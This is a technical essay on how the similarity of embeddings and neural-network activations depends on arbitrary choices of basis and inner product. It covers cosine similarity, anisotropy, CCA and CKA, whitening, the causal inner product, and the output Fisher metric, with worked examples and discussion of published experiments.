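Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) learn a vector v for each word from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. They also learn a vector u for each word in its role as a neighbour, and the training objective depends on the two sets only through the products u^T v. As *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) points out for word2vec, multiplying every v by an invertible matrix A and every u by A^-T therefore leaves the fit to the text unchanged. This means the neighbour vectors transform as dual vectors, by the contragredient law.

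After training, researchers usually compare words by the cosine between their v's. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, pointed out that applying any invertible A leaves the fit unchanged, but only rotations, reflections and a change of overall scale preserve all the cosines. For vectors with 300 entries, this leaves 45,149 independent ways to change the cosines without affecting the fit.

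WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 compare cosines with human ratings of how similar two words are. Multiplying 300-dimensional GloVe vectors by each of 1,000 random matrices gave a wide range of scores on these tests. The original vectors scored near the top of the range, but some of the random versions beat them. Part of the spread may come from random diagonal matrices that nearly erase some coordinates.

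A search for the best diagonal matrix raised word2vec's rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.700 to 0.797 on WordSim-353, and from 0.441 to 0.583 on SimLex-999. The search tuned its 300 scale factors on the same word pairs used for scoring, so the new vectors may be no better on other words. Still, the result shows how much a test score can depend on a choice of coordinates that training doesn't determine.

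Some earlier researchers used this freedom without describing it that way. They built word vectors from the singular value decomposition of a table of word counts and tuned the exponent on the singular values. Carrington and colleagues show that every exponent fits the table equally well, so the tuning only picks one solution from a much larger set. In their tests, arbitrary diagonal matrices worked about as well as the singular values.

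### Two ways to train a recommender

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied models that recommend items such as films. Let X be a table with one row per user and one column per item, recording what each user has consumed. The model learns two matrices, C and B, with one row per item and k columns, and predicts X by XCB^T. Each row of B is an item's embedding, and each row of XC is a user's. Steck and colleagues compare two training objectives:

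1. ‖X − XCB^T‖² + λ‖CB^T‖²
2. ‖X − XCB^T‖² + λ(‖XC‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Both objectives reward accurate predictions and penalise large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty.

The first objective depends on C and B only through CB^T. Replacing C by CD and B by BD^-1, for any invertible diagonal matrix D, therefore changes the cosines between items without changing the objective or any prediction. In the extreme case, where the model has as many embedding dimensions as items, some D makes the rows of B orthonormal. The cosine between any two different items is then zero, so each item is similar only to itself, which Steck and colleagues call "quite a bizarre result". They consider only rotations and diagonal matrices, but any invertible matrix would preserve CB^T. With as many dimensions as items, an invertible B could become any other invertible matrix,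 so the item cosines could take almost any values.

The second objective penalises the two sets of embeddings separately, which fixes their relative scale. Suppose one column of XC has length 1 and the matching column of B has length 4. Ignoring λ, they add 1 + 16 = 17 to the penalty. Doubling the first column and halving the second leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces this to 4 + 4 = 8, so minimising the objective makes the two lengths equal. The embeddings can still be rotated or reflected, but this does not change their cosines.

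Steck and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Under the first objective, three reasonable choices of D gave the same predictions but very different tables of item cosines. The second objective gave a single table. Steck and colleagues left open whether its cosines are the best measure of similarity, because a penalty on the size of the weights has no obvious connection with meaning.

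*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) attributes the problem to training with dot products and then measuring cosines. Bouhsine argues that the free rescaling disappears if training forces every item embedding to have length 1. This is usually true, but his proof overlooks that a larger factor on one coordinate can compensate for a smaller factor on another. Suppose every item has the embedding (1, 1)/√2 or (1, −1)/√2. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1. Applying the inverse factors to the user embeddings keeps the predictions the same, but the cosine between the two item embeddings rises from 0 to 0.5. With enough variety among the items, no such rescaling exists. Many sentence and image encoders also normalise their vectors during training, so their training objective uses the cosine.

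### Changing the cosines of a trained network

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tested how much cosines change in trained neural networks. Cain multiplied a hidden activation h by an invertible matrix D and replaced the final classifier's weights W with WD^-1, which cancels D and leaves the output unchanged.

The first network was a two-layer perceptron trained on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The logits changed by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error, and no prediction changed. But the cosine similarity between two activations changed by 0.1328 on average.

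Cain also listed each activation's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. He compared the lists by their Jaccard overlap, the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in either, which averaged 0.7209. He concludes that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed, but this average is consistent with a figure anywhere between 16% and 28%. For example, replacing two of the ten neighbours leaves eight shared out of twelve different ones, so a 20% change lowers the overlap to 8/12, or 0.67.

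The second network was a small convolutional network that reached 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its predictions again stayed the same. The average change in cosine was smaller, at 0.0501, but the neighbour overlap was almost the same, at 0.7228. When most cosines are close together, small changes are enough to reorder them.

On the CIFAR-10 network, Cain then varied the condition number κ of D, which is the ratio of the most to the least that D stretches any vector. At κ = 1, D is a rotation or reflection, and the cosines did not change. At κ = 20, the cosines changed by about 0.08 on average, the neighbour overlap was about 0.63, and about 37% of activations had a different nearest neighbour.

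These averages are far below the largest possible change. Take two activations x and y at right angles, scaled so that Dx and Dy have length 1. Because x and y are at right angles, x + y and x − y are equally long, so D can make one of them at most κ times as long as the other. If c is the new cosine, their new squared lengths are 2 + 2c and 2 − 2c. This gives (1 + c)/(1 − c) ≤ κ², or

c ≤ (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1).

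For κ = 3 the limit is 0.8, which the earlier example with A = diag(3, 1) reaches. For κ = 20 it is 0.995. Few pairs of real activations reach the limit, because their sum and difference would have to lie along the directions that D stretches most and least.

The experiments changed one layer at a time in small networks without a residual stream or normalisation. Cain acknowledges that both features could restrict the changes available in a transformer. On the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, every allowed change has κ = 1, and Cain found no effect at that value. His result applies more directly to keys and values.

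Even in Cain's networks, most choices of D may not strictly be gauge transformations. If the hidden layer ends in a ReLU, as is usual, only reorderings and positive rescalings of its neurons qualify. Any other D adds an extra matrix between the ReLU and the classifier, so the result computes the same function with a different architecture. But rescaling each neuron by a different positive factor can still give D a condition number of 20, so the cosines in such a network depend on arbitrary choices.

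### When a few directions dominate

Even a gauge-invariant cosine can carry little information about the activations. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in three language models. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors are not spread evenly over all directions, which researchers call anisotropy.

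A cosine should be compared with a baseline, such as the average cosine between random words. If that average is 0.99, two occurrences of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random average. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a similar correction because unrelated questions had average cosines above 0.90 in several Qwen models.

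A common mean vector is enough to cause this. Write each activation as m + r, where m is the mean over many texts and r is the deviation from it, with average squared length s². The dot product of two unrelated activations averages |m|², because the deviations cancel out, and each has a squared length of about |m|² + s². The average cosine is therefore roughly

|m|²/(|m|² + s²).

If the mean is ten times as long as a typical deviation, this is 100/101, or 0.99.

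*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports values this high in recent models. The average cosine between random hidden states was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and OPT-6.7B, and 0.86 in BLOOM-560M, the lowest of the six models tabulated.

They also counted how many principal components (the directions of greatest variance) account for 98% of the variance in one layer of each model. The count was 2 for Qwen3-8B and 3,477 for OPT-6.7B. The average cosine alone can't distinguish these cases. Subtracting the mean should leave OPT's activations spread over thousands of directions, but two directions would still dominate Qwen's.

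Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the problem to individual coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. In two layers of XLNet, a 2019 language model, one of the 768 coordinates contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In the last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. By these figures, that coordinate accounts for nearly 99% of a typical vector's squared length.

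A large coordinate that never varied would raise every cosine without greatly changing which pairs look most similar. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest contributors and measured how well the recomputed cosines explained the original ones. In XLNet's last layer, the cosines explained only 2.8% of the original variance after one coordinate was removed. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one was removed, but only 23% after three were. The dominant coordinates therefore also determined which tokens looked alike.

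Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the change in the models' predicted distribution. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones with the largest effects, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Such coordinates can still matter to the computation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a few coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median in every transformer it examined. According to the paper, these largely determine the number the next norm divides by, so a small error in one of them disturbs all the others.

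### Corrections that depend on the basis

As a remedy, Timkey and van Schijndel standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. However, the standardised cosine depends on the basis, even where the plain cosine does not.

Suppose the activations in a two-dimensional stream have variance 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Standardising divides the first coordinate by 10, so it no longer dominates. Now rotate the stream by 45 degrees, which doesn't change an RMSNorm model's outputs if the weights are adjusted to match. The high-variance direction then lies midway between the axes, and both coordinates have variance 50.5. Standardising now divides both by the same number, so that direction still dominates and the cosines change only because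 the mean is subtracted.

The same issue affects the alternatives to cosine tested in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026). The paper scored 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, using seven datasets of sentence pairs with known labels. On the ten encoders whose variance was well spread, no alternative improved on cosine by a useful margin. On the nine where a few directions held much of the variance, comparing the rank order of the two vectors' coordinates raised the correlation with the labels by 0.053 on average. GPT-2 gained most from the alternatives. One coordinate held 41% of its variance, and random sentence pairs had an average cosine of 0.996.

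Ranking works because it treats an enormous coordinate only as the largest one, however large it is. But a rotation can spread that coordinate's size over all the others and change the ranks. Rotation preserves cosine similarity, so in an RMSNorm model the rank-based measure is less invariant than the cosine it replaces, even though it performed better.

Removing the leading principal components does not have this drawback, because the components rotate with the activations. When Parupudi removed ten from each of the nine encoders, the average correlation between cosine and the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the leading components lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, so those directions held useful information. Whitening is a more thorough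 correction that rescales all the directions.

### Comparing two models

When activations come from two different models, we usually have no reason to expect their coordinates to match, and the models may differ in width. Researchers therefore run both models on the same n inputs and compare the patterns in the two sets of activations. The common methods differ in which transformations of the activations leave their results unchanged.

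Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a linear function of the first model's activations and a linear function of the second's whose values are as strongly correlated as possible. It then repeats this for further pairs that are uncorrelated with those already found. The correlations therefore don't change if either model's activations are shifted or transformed by an invertible linear map.

SVCCA first reduces each model's activations to their leading principal components and then applies CCA. As Yao and colleagues point out, the first step depends on the inner product, and the second cannot undo that. Suppose one model's activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and an equivalent copy of the model triples the second coordinate, so its variances are 4 and 9. CCA alone gives the maximum score of 1. If SVCCA keeps one component from each model, it keeps the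 first coordinate of the original and the second of the copy. These are uncorrelated, so the score is 0.

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) subtracts the mean activation from each set and makes a table of the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. It then treats the two tables as long vectors and takes their cosine. Cain describes CCA and CKA together as attempts to reduce the dependence on coordinates, but CKA reduces it less. In the example above, CKA gives (4·4 + 1·9)/√((4² + 1²)(4² + 9²)), or about 0.62, for two copies that CCA treats as identical.

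Nearest-neighbour agreement finds the inputs closest to each input in two models and measures how much the two lists overlap. Cain's Jaccard scores measure this overlap for two copies of one network. The copies made identical predictions, but their overlap was 0.72, which would normally suggest that the models differ somewhat.

| Measure | Changes to either model that it ignores |
|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, and shifts |
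| SVCCA | Rotations, reflections, overall scale and shifts |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections, overall scale and shifts |
| Neighbour agreement, by Euclidean distance | Rotations, reflections, overall scale and shifts |
| Neighbour agreement, by cosine | Rotations, reflections and overall scale |

All five measures are safe for comparing the residual streams of two RMSNorm models. For keys in plain attention, only CCA is unaffected by every change that the architecture allows.

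An invariant measure can still be uninformative. Holmström and colleagues used several measures to compare how each of 21 models represents the same content in different languages. They then checked whether the scores predicted how well a model fine-tuned on English tasks would perform in other languages. Linear CKA showed no association with that performance. A measure based on each token's nearest neighbours had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it, and the association remained after they controlled for model size and family. The two measures are invariant to nearly the same transformations, so only a test like this can show which is more useful.

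### The limit on full invariance

Measures that are unchanged by every invertible map never count a change of basis as a real difference, but they can miss real differences. The best argument against using only these measures is a 2019 result by Kornblith and others, which Yao and colleagues cite. If there are no more inputs than dimensions, and each model's activations are linearly independent, such a measure cannot distinguish the two models.

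Let x_1, …, x_n be one model's activations and y_1, …, y_n the other's, both in d dimensions. Assume each set is linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d. We can then extend each set to a basis, so some invertible matrix sends every x_i to y_i. A similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible maps must therefore give the two sets the same score as two identical sets. With 500 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, CCA would give a perfect score to a trained model compared with random numbers.

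The number of inputs, n, must be much larger than the number of dimensions, d. For two unrelated sets of random activations, the average squared canonical correlation is d/(n − 1) once n − 1 is at least d. With d = 4,096, this is 0.41 for 10,000 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. A language model produces an activation at every token, so 100,000 are easy to collect from ordinary text, although neighbouring tokens are not independent samples. A study that uses a few hundred handwritten prompts can't get enough inputs this way.

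This result shows the drawback of ignoring more transformations than the architecture requires. On the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, for example, CCA discards angles that no gauge transformation can change, so it needs far more data. The result does not justify using cosines where the architecture leaves them arbitrary.

The choice also affects broad claims about whether models learn the same things. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the claim that different models converge on a shared representation. Yao and colleagues argue that its truth depends on which representations count as the same. Convergence is almost trivial on a small sample if any invertible map is allowed, but models with different widths and vocabularies will generally fail the test if all distances must match exactly. Existing tests mostly use measures that ignore only rotations, scale and shifts, so any convergence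 they find is in angles and relative distances.

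## Which inner product can be justified?

Gauge invariance alone does not determine which inner product to use, because several that we can compute from a model's weights or activations transform correctly but give different values. To choose one, we have to decide what lengths and angles should measure.

The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) from earlier have a cosine of about 0.98 under the dot product. If activations typically vary by 10 along the first coordinate and by 1 along the second, dividing by these amounts gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. If the unembedding uses only the second coordinate, comparing the two original activations by the logits they produce gives a cosine of −1.

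### Whitening the activations

Let μ be the average activation h over a collection of text, and let Σ_h = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)^T] be the covariance matrix. Whitening uses the inner product G = Σ_h^-1. When h becomes Ah, the covariance becomes AΣ_hA^T, and its inverse is A^-T Σ_h^-1 A^-1, which matches the transformation law for inner products.

The name comes from the whitened activations z = Σ_h^-1/2 (h − μ), whose covariance is the identity matrix, so their variance is the same in every direction. The dot product of two whitened activations equals the inner product of the centred originals under Σ_h^-1.

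This metric measures the difference between two activations relative to how much activations ordinarily vary over the text. If an activation moves by x, the score of a linear probe β changes by β^T x, and the variance of that score over the text is β^T Σ_h β. The squared length x^T Σ_h^-1 x is the largest value of (β^T x)²/(β^T Σ_h β) over all probes. Two activations are therefore far apart if some linear probe separates them by many standard deviations of its score.

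The matching inner product on V* is Σ_h itself. The cosine between two probes under this inner product is the correlation between their scores over the text. This gives the similarity of two probes a clear meaning, which their plain dot product lacks.

Whitening determines coordinates only up to a rotation or reflection, so two equivalent copies of a model can have different whitened coordinates but the same cosines. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) similarly proves that, under whitening constraints, the problem of matching two sets of representations becomes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), whose solution is fixed only up to an orthogonal matrix.

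Whitening works at every reading point, including the keys of a plain attention head, and subtracting the mean removes any vector that all the keys share. Whitening also keeps a few dominant directions from determining the result. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses it for this reason when testing whether an image embedding is a sum of separate parts, one per concept, since the dominant directions alone could otherwise produce a high score.

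The main drawback of whitening is how much data it needs. In d = 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has 8,390,656 independent entries. As with CCA, too few activations give a result that contains no information about them. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the centred activations. If we whiten with the pseudo-inverse of their covariance, the table of dot products is n times the projection onto the column space of X. When n is at most d + 1 and the activations are in general position, that space consists of all lists of n numbers that sum to zero. The table then has n − 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. With one activation from each of 500 prompts, the cosine between any two different activations is −1/499, whatever the prompts were about.

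Researchers often add a small multiple of the identity, τI, to the covariance to invert it safely. This reintroduces the ordinary dot product, because τI stays the same when the coordinates change. In an RMSNorm stream, the only new dependence is on the overall scale, but for keys the cosines depend on the basis again.

Whitening also depends on which text we use, and it ignores whether the network reads a direction. A direction with tiny variance counts as much as any other, even if it contains only noise. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) connects whitening to prediction more closely, but only by approximating the training loss with a quadratic upper bound. It shows that, after whitening, minimising this bound aligns the activations with the output directions that predict the next token, through an eigenvalue problem like that of CCA.

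### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues start with concepts instead of activations. They define a binary concept as a property of the output that can change on its own, such as whether a word is English or French. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable because they cannot vary independently.

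A concept W has two representations. The unembedding representation u_W is a dual vector. For every pair of tokens that differ only in W, the theory assumes that the difference between their unembedding rows is a positive multiple of u_W. The embedding representation h_W is a vector in V. Adding it to the final activation makes one value of W more likely, but does not affect any concept Z that is separable from W. Since log-probability ratios are pairings, this means

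u_W^T h_W > 0 and u_Z^T h_W = 0.

These conditions don't require an inner product. Park and colleagues then define a causal inner product as an inner product on V*, with matrix M, for which u_W^T M u_Z = 0 whenever the concepts W and Z are separable. Their main theorem is that multiplying a concept's unembedding representation by M gives its embedding representation, up to a positive factor.

The vector Mu_W has a positive pairing with u_W, because M is positive definite, and a zero pairing with u_Z for every concept Z separable from W. If u_W and the representations of d − 1 concepts separable from W form a basis of V*, only one direction in V satisfies these conditions. The vector h_W also satisfies them, so Mu_W and h_W point in the same direction.

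Finding M directly would require the representations of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that the scores of a randomly drawn vocabulary token on two separable concepts, h_W^T u and h_Z^T u, are uncorrelated. For example, we learn little about whether a random word refers to a man or a woman from knowing that it is French.

Let Σ_u be the covariance of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary, and let the columns of C be the representations u_1, …, u_d of d mutually separable concepts, scaled so that u_i^T M u_i = 1. Then C^T M C = I, which gives M^-1 = CC^T. The covariance between a random token's scores on concepts i and j is u_i^T M Σ_u M u_j. By assumption it is zero when i and j differ, so C^T M Σ_u M C is a diagonal matrix E. Since C^T M = C^-1,

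Σ_u = C E C^T.

If E is the identity, the right-hand side is M^-1, and so M = Σ_u^-1.

The entries of E are the variances of the d scores, and nothing in the theory makes them equal. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these d numbers. The choice can affect the cosine between directions that mix concepts. If two separable concepts have representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), then M = I and M = diag(1, 9) both make them orthogonal. But the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0 with M = I and −0.8 with M = diag(1, 9).

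The formula gives the same inner product between dual vectors in every basis. When u becomes A^-T u, Σ_u becomes A^-T Σ_u A^-1 and its inverse becomes A Σ_u^-1 A^T, so the factors of A cancel in the inner product. Adding the same vector to every unembedding row doesn't change the covariance.

For activations, the matching inner product is Σ_u, not its inverse. The squared length x^T Σ_u x is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the logit changes that adding x to the final activation would cause. Σ_u^-1 has the wrong transformation law for activations, so cosines computed with it change whenever a change of basis stretches some directions more than others.

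This metric takes little compute, since it needs only the unembedding matrix. But it applies only to the last layer and counts rare tokens as much as common ones. It also handles only concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. For example, "actor" and "actress" differ in gender but also in length.

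### The LLaMA-2 experiment

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a 2023 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, gender, capitalisation and four pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 token pairs. They estimated its u_W by averaging the differences between the two rows in each pair.

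They first checked whether the differences between the paired tokens point in a similar direction for each concept. For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the pair's own difference onto it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences lined up with the estimated direction much better than those of random token pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

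They then computed the causal inner product between every pair of concepts. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal. The main exceptions were groups of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language concepts. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language concept except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this exception arises because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

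The ordinary dot product did better than Park and colleagues expected, also making most separable concepts nearly orthogonal. But it gave the concept frequent⇒infrequent a large overlap with many unrelated concepts, which the causal inner product reduced. In Gemma-2B, a smaller Google model, the dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal inner product still did. The researchers also added Σ_u^-1 u_W to final activations and found that this changed the intended logits but hardly affected the others. That result largely follows from the near-zero inner products, because logits change linearly with the final activations.

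### Would random directions look the same?

Critics object that whitening makes almost any two directions nearly orthogonal, so small inner products are weak evidence that the model represents independent concepts. The algebra supports this objection. We can write the difference between two groups of tokens as a list c of V coefficients that sum to zero, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. After whitening, the inner product of two such differences is V c^T Π c', where Π is the projection onto the column space of the centred unembedding matrix. If the model had as many dimensions as tokens, Π would leave c and c' unchanged. Any two differences with no tokens in common would then be exactly orthogonal, whatever the unembedding matrix contained.

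Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, so the result is only approximate. For a random unembedding matrix, the cosine between two such differences is typically about 1/√d, which is about 0.016 with 4,096 dimensions. An untrained model would therefore pass a test that only requires the cosine between male⇒female and English⇒French to be close to zero.

The same problem affects a later extension of the theory to hierarchies. The extension predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and plots for Gemma-2B matched this prediction. But if whitening gives every token a vector of length 1 at right angles to the rest, arbitrary categories pass the same test. If any three tokens a, b and c are treated as a category and represented by their average m, then m·(a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, even if the tokens have nothing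 in common.

Critics ran controls on the hierarchical version. Words for joy looked roughly orthogonal to words for sadness, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Five categories of unrelated objects gave the same pattern as animals did, and so did a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

The objection applies directly only to the small inner products, because a random matrix would usually not produce the large ones. But some of the large ones can be explained by shared words. For example, verb⇒3pSg and verb⇒Ved both use "accept", in the pairs "accept, accepts" and "accept, accepted". Even if all the token vectors were orthogonal and equally long, these two differences would have a cosine of 0.5. The overlap between capitalisation and languages is harder to explain this way. The leave-one-out test is also better evidence, because in a random matrix one pair's difference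 would not predict another's. It supports the claim that concepts have directions, but it does not show that Σ_u^-1 is the right way to measure angles between them.

The causal inner product is still in use. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to language concepts and treats near-zero values as approximate separability, so the 1/√d baseline matters. Some evidence suggests that whitening helps in practice. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, on a model's unembedding rows. Without whitening, the learned features had no coherent meaning. Whitening may help because it stops a few directions from dominating the training loss, which it could do even if the theory of concepts were false.

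Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, separated these two explanations. They carried concept vectors from one language to another in 17 models and 4 language pairs, using the rotation that best matched the two languages. They also tried whitening the vectors first, either with the unembedding covariance or with a fake covariance that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Neither kind of whitening helped noticeably. The real covariance beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and the fake one beat it in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95).

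This counts against using the causal inner product to translate between languages, but the test may not have applied it correctly. The test whitened with Σ_u^-1/2, which suits dual vectors. But the paper's main concept vectors are differences between activations, which should be transformed with Σ_u^1/2 instead.

Another finding in the same paper fits the theory better. Acharya and colleagues found that the activation differences for a concept lie mostly in directions where the unembedding rows vary little, while differences between unembedding rows lie more in directions where they vary a lot. They suggest that the network rotates meaning into low-variance directions as it processes text. But Park and colleagues' theorem already predicts such a contrast, because h_W is proportional to Σ_u^-1 u_W. Suppose Σ_u = diag(9, 1) and u_W = (1, 1). Then Σ_u^-1 u_W = (1/9, 1), and the high-variance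 direction's share of the squared length falls from 50% to about 1%. The evidence for the pattern in activations is also weaker than it first appears, because the pattern held in all 17 models against a uniform baseline but in only 13 against random directions.

### The output Fisher metric

The causal inner product treats all tokens alike, even those the model considers impossible in the current context. The output Fisher metric weights each token by its predicted probability p_t:

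H = Σ_t p_t (u_t − ū)(u_t − ū)^T = W_U^T (diag(p) − pp^T) W_U,

where ū = Σ_t p_t u_t is the average unembedding row under the prediction. If every token has the same probability, H is exactly Σ_u. The causal inner product on activations is therefore the output Fisher metric of a model that has no idea what comes next.

H measures how much a small change in the final activation alters the prediction. Let Z(h) = Σ_t exp(u_t^T h), so that log p_t = u_t^T h − log Z(h). If h moves by δ, the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is

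KL = log Z(h + δ) − log Z(h) − ū^T δ.

The gradient of log Z is ū and its matrix of second derivatives is H. Expanding log Z(h + δ) to second order cancels the term ū^T δ, leaving

KL = ½ δ^T H δ, plus terms of third order in δ.

When the basis changes, each u_t − ū becomes A^-T (u_t − ū), so H becomes A^-T H A^-1. Adding the same vector to every row also adds it to ū, so the differences u_t − ū, and therefore H, don't change.

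Suppose three tokens have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). At h = (0, 0) they are equally likely, and H has rows (2/9, −1/9) and (−1/9, 2/9). Moving by (0.1, 0) should give a KL divergence of ½ × 2/9 × 0.01, or about 0.00111, and the true value is about 0.00112. At h = (5, 0) the first token has a probability of nearly 99%, and the same move changes the prediction about 17 times less. The cosine under H between (1, 0) and (0, 1) also changes, from −0.5 at the first point to about −0.70 at the second.

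H differs from one activation to another, so it compares small changes that start from the same activation and does not define a single cosine between activations from different prompts. To compare two prompts, we can measure the distance between their predicted distributions, or average H over many contexts to get one constant inner product. The average transforms correctly under a change of basis because every H transforms by the same rule.

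One argument for this metric is Chentsov's theorem, which says that the Fisher metric is the only one on probability distributions, up to scale, that keeps distances the same whenever a change to the outcomes preserves statistical information. For example, splitting one outcome into two by an independent coin toss does not change any distance. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) adds the practical reason that two activations can be close in ordinary distance and still give very different predictions.

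H is not always a full inner product, because it can give some directions zero length. Mabrok notes that its rank is at most the smaller of d and one less than the number of tokens. When the model gives almost all the probability to one next token, H is close to zero in every direction, and cosines computed from it become sensitive to the tiny probabilities of the other tokens.

### Pulling the metric back to earlier layers

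For an activation h at an earlier layer, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to h. A small change δ at that layer changes the final activation by about Jδ, so its effect on the prediction is about ½ δ^T J^T H J δ. The matrix

G = J^T H J

is the pullback of the output Fisher metric. If the earlier layer's basis changes by A and the final layer's by B, J becomes BJA^-1 and H becomes B^-T H B^-1. The factors of B cancel, leaving A^-T G A^-1. The metric is therefore valid at any reading point, including the keys of a single head.

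G describes the effect on one prediction in one context. A change at one position can also affect predictions at later positions through attention, and we can include those effects by adding the corresponding matrices. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) applies the pullback to the residual stream at all positions together and uses each token's share of the trace to score how much that token matters to the prediction. The trace of a bilinear form depends on the basis, so this score also requires an inner product. In an RMSNorm stream, the dot product can serve as that inner product, and comparisons between tokens in the same layer are then gauge invariant.

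The largest test so far is in Picozzi's *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, a single-author preprint from September 2026. Much of the test uses open models from the Pythia series, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and it also includes models from other families.

Picozzi first checked the approximate formula for KL divergence. He made small changes to activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through 11 models from six families, which gave 99 measurements. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The approximation works for small changes in real networks without a fitted scale factor.

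He also tested whether the metric can identify which features matter. In Pythia-410M, he removed single features of a sparse autoencoder from activations 303 times and measured the effect on the prediction. The quantity ½ δ^T G δ, where δ is the change caused by removing the feature, had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the true KL divergence. The feature's activation strength had a correlation of 0.896. The Fisher estimate was better, but in this test activation strength, which takes less computation, gave a similar ranking.

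Picozzi gave ten models the same 200 sentence beginnings. For each model, he calculated the Fisher–Rao distance between each pair of its predictions p and p', which is 2 arccos Σ_t √(p_t p'_t). He then measured how similarly the models ranked the pairs by distance. This works even for models with different vocabularies, because each distance compares two predictions of the same model. The average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for cosine distances between activations at the middle layer and 0.61 at the last.

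In his tests, random changes of basis lowered the agreement between activations but did not change the output distances. All these models learned to predict similar text, though, so we should expect their predictions to agree. The comparison also doesn't show how well the activations would agree under a better inner product, such as the one given by whitening.

In another experiment, Picozzi tested whether predictions determine the important output directions. Picozzi estimated a 32-dimensional subspace of these directions from Pythia-6.9B, tilted it towards the corresponding subspaces of four smaller Pythia models, and refitted the remaining parameters. The loss on new text grew in proportion to the squared distance from the original subspace (R² ≥ 0.9999), but any smooth loss behaves roughly like this near its minimum. A more informative result is that the loss grew 1.14 to 1.27 times as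 fast for tilts towards the other models' subspaces as for tilts in random directions.

Between ranks 2 and 80, the eigenvalues of H fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. By this rule, a small step along the 80th direction changes the prediction about 40 times less, measured by KL divergence, than an equally small step along the 2nd. The eigenvalues of H depend on the basis, so these figures apply to the coordinates Picozzi used.

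Many applications need the inverse of G, but G usually has eigenvalues close to zero. Picozzi therefore adds αR, where R is another inner product. In most experiments he sets R to the identity, which implicitly uses the dot product, just as adding τI to a covariance does. When he changed the basis of the activations and transformed R to match, the resulting direction stayed the same to within 10^-12, but it changed substantially if he reset R to the identity.

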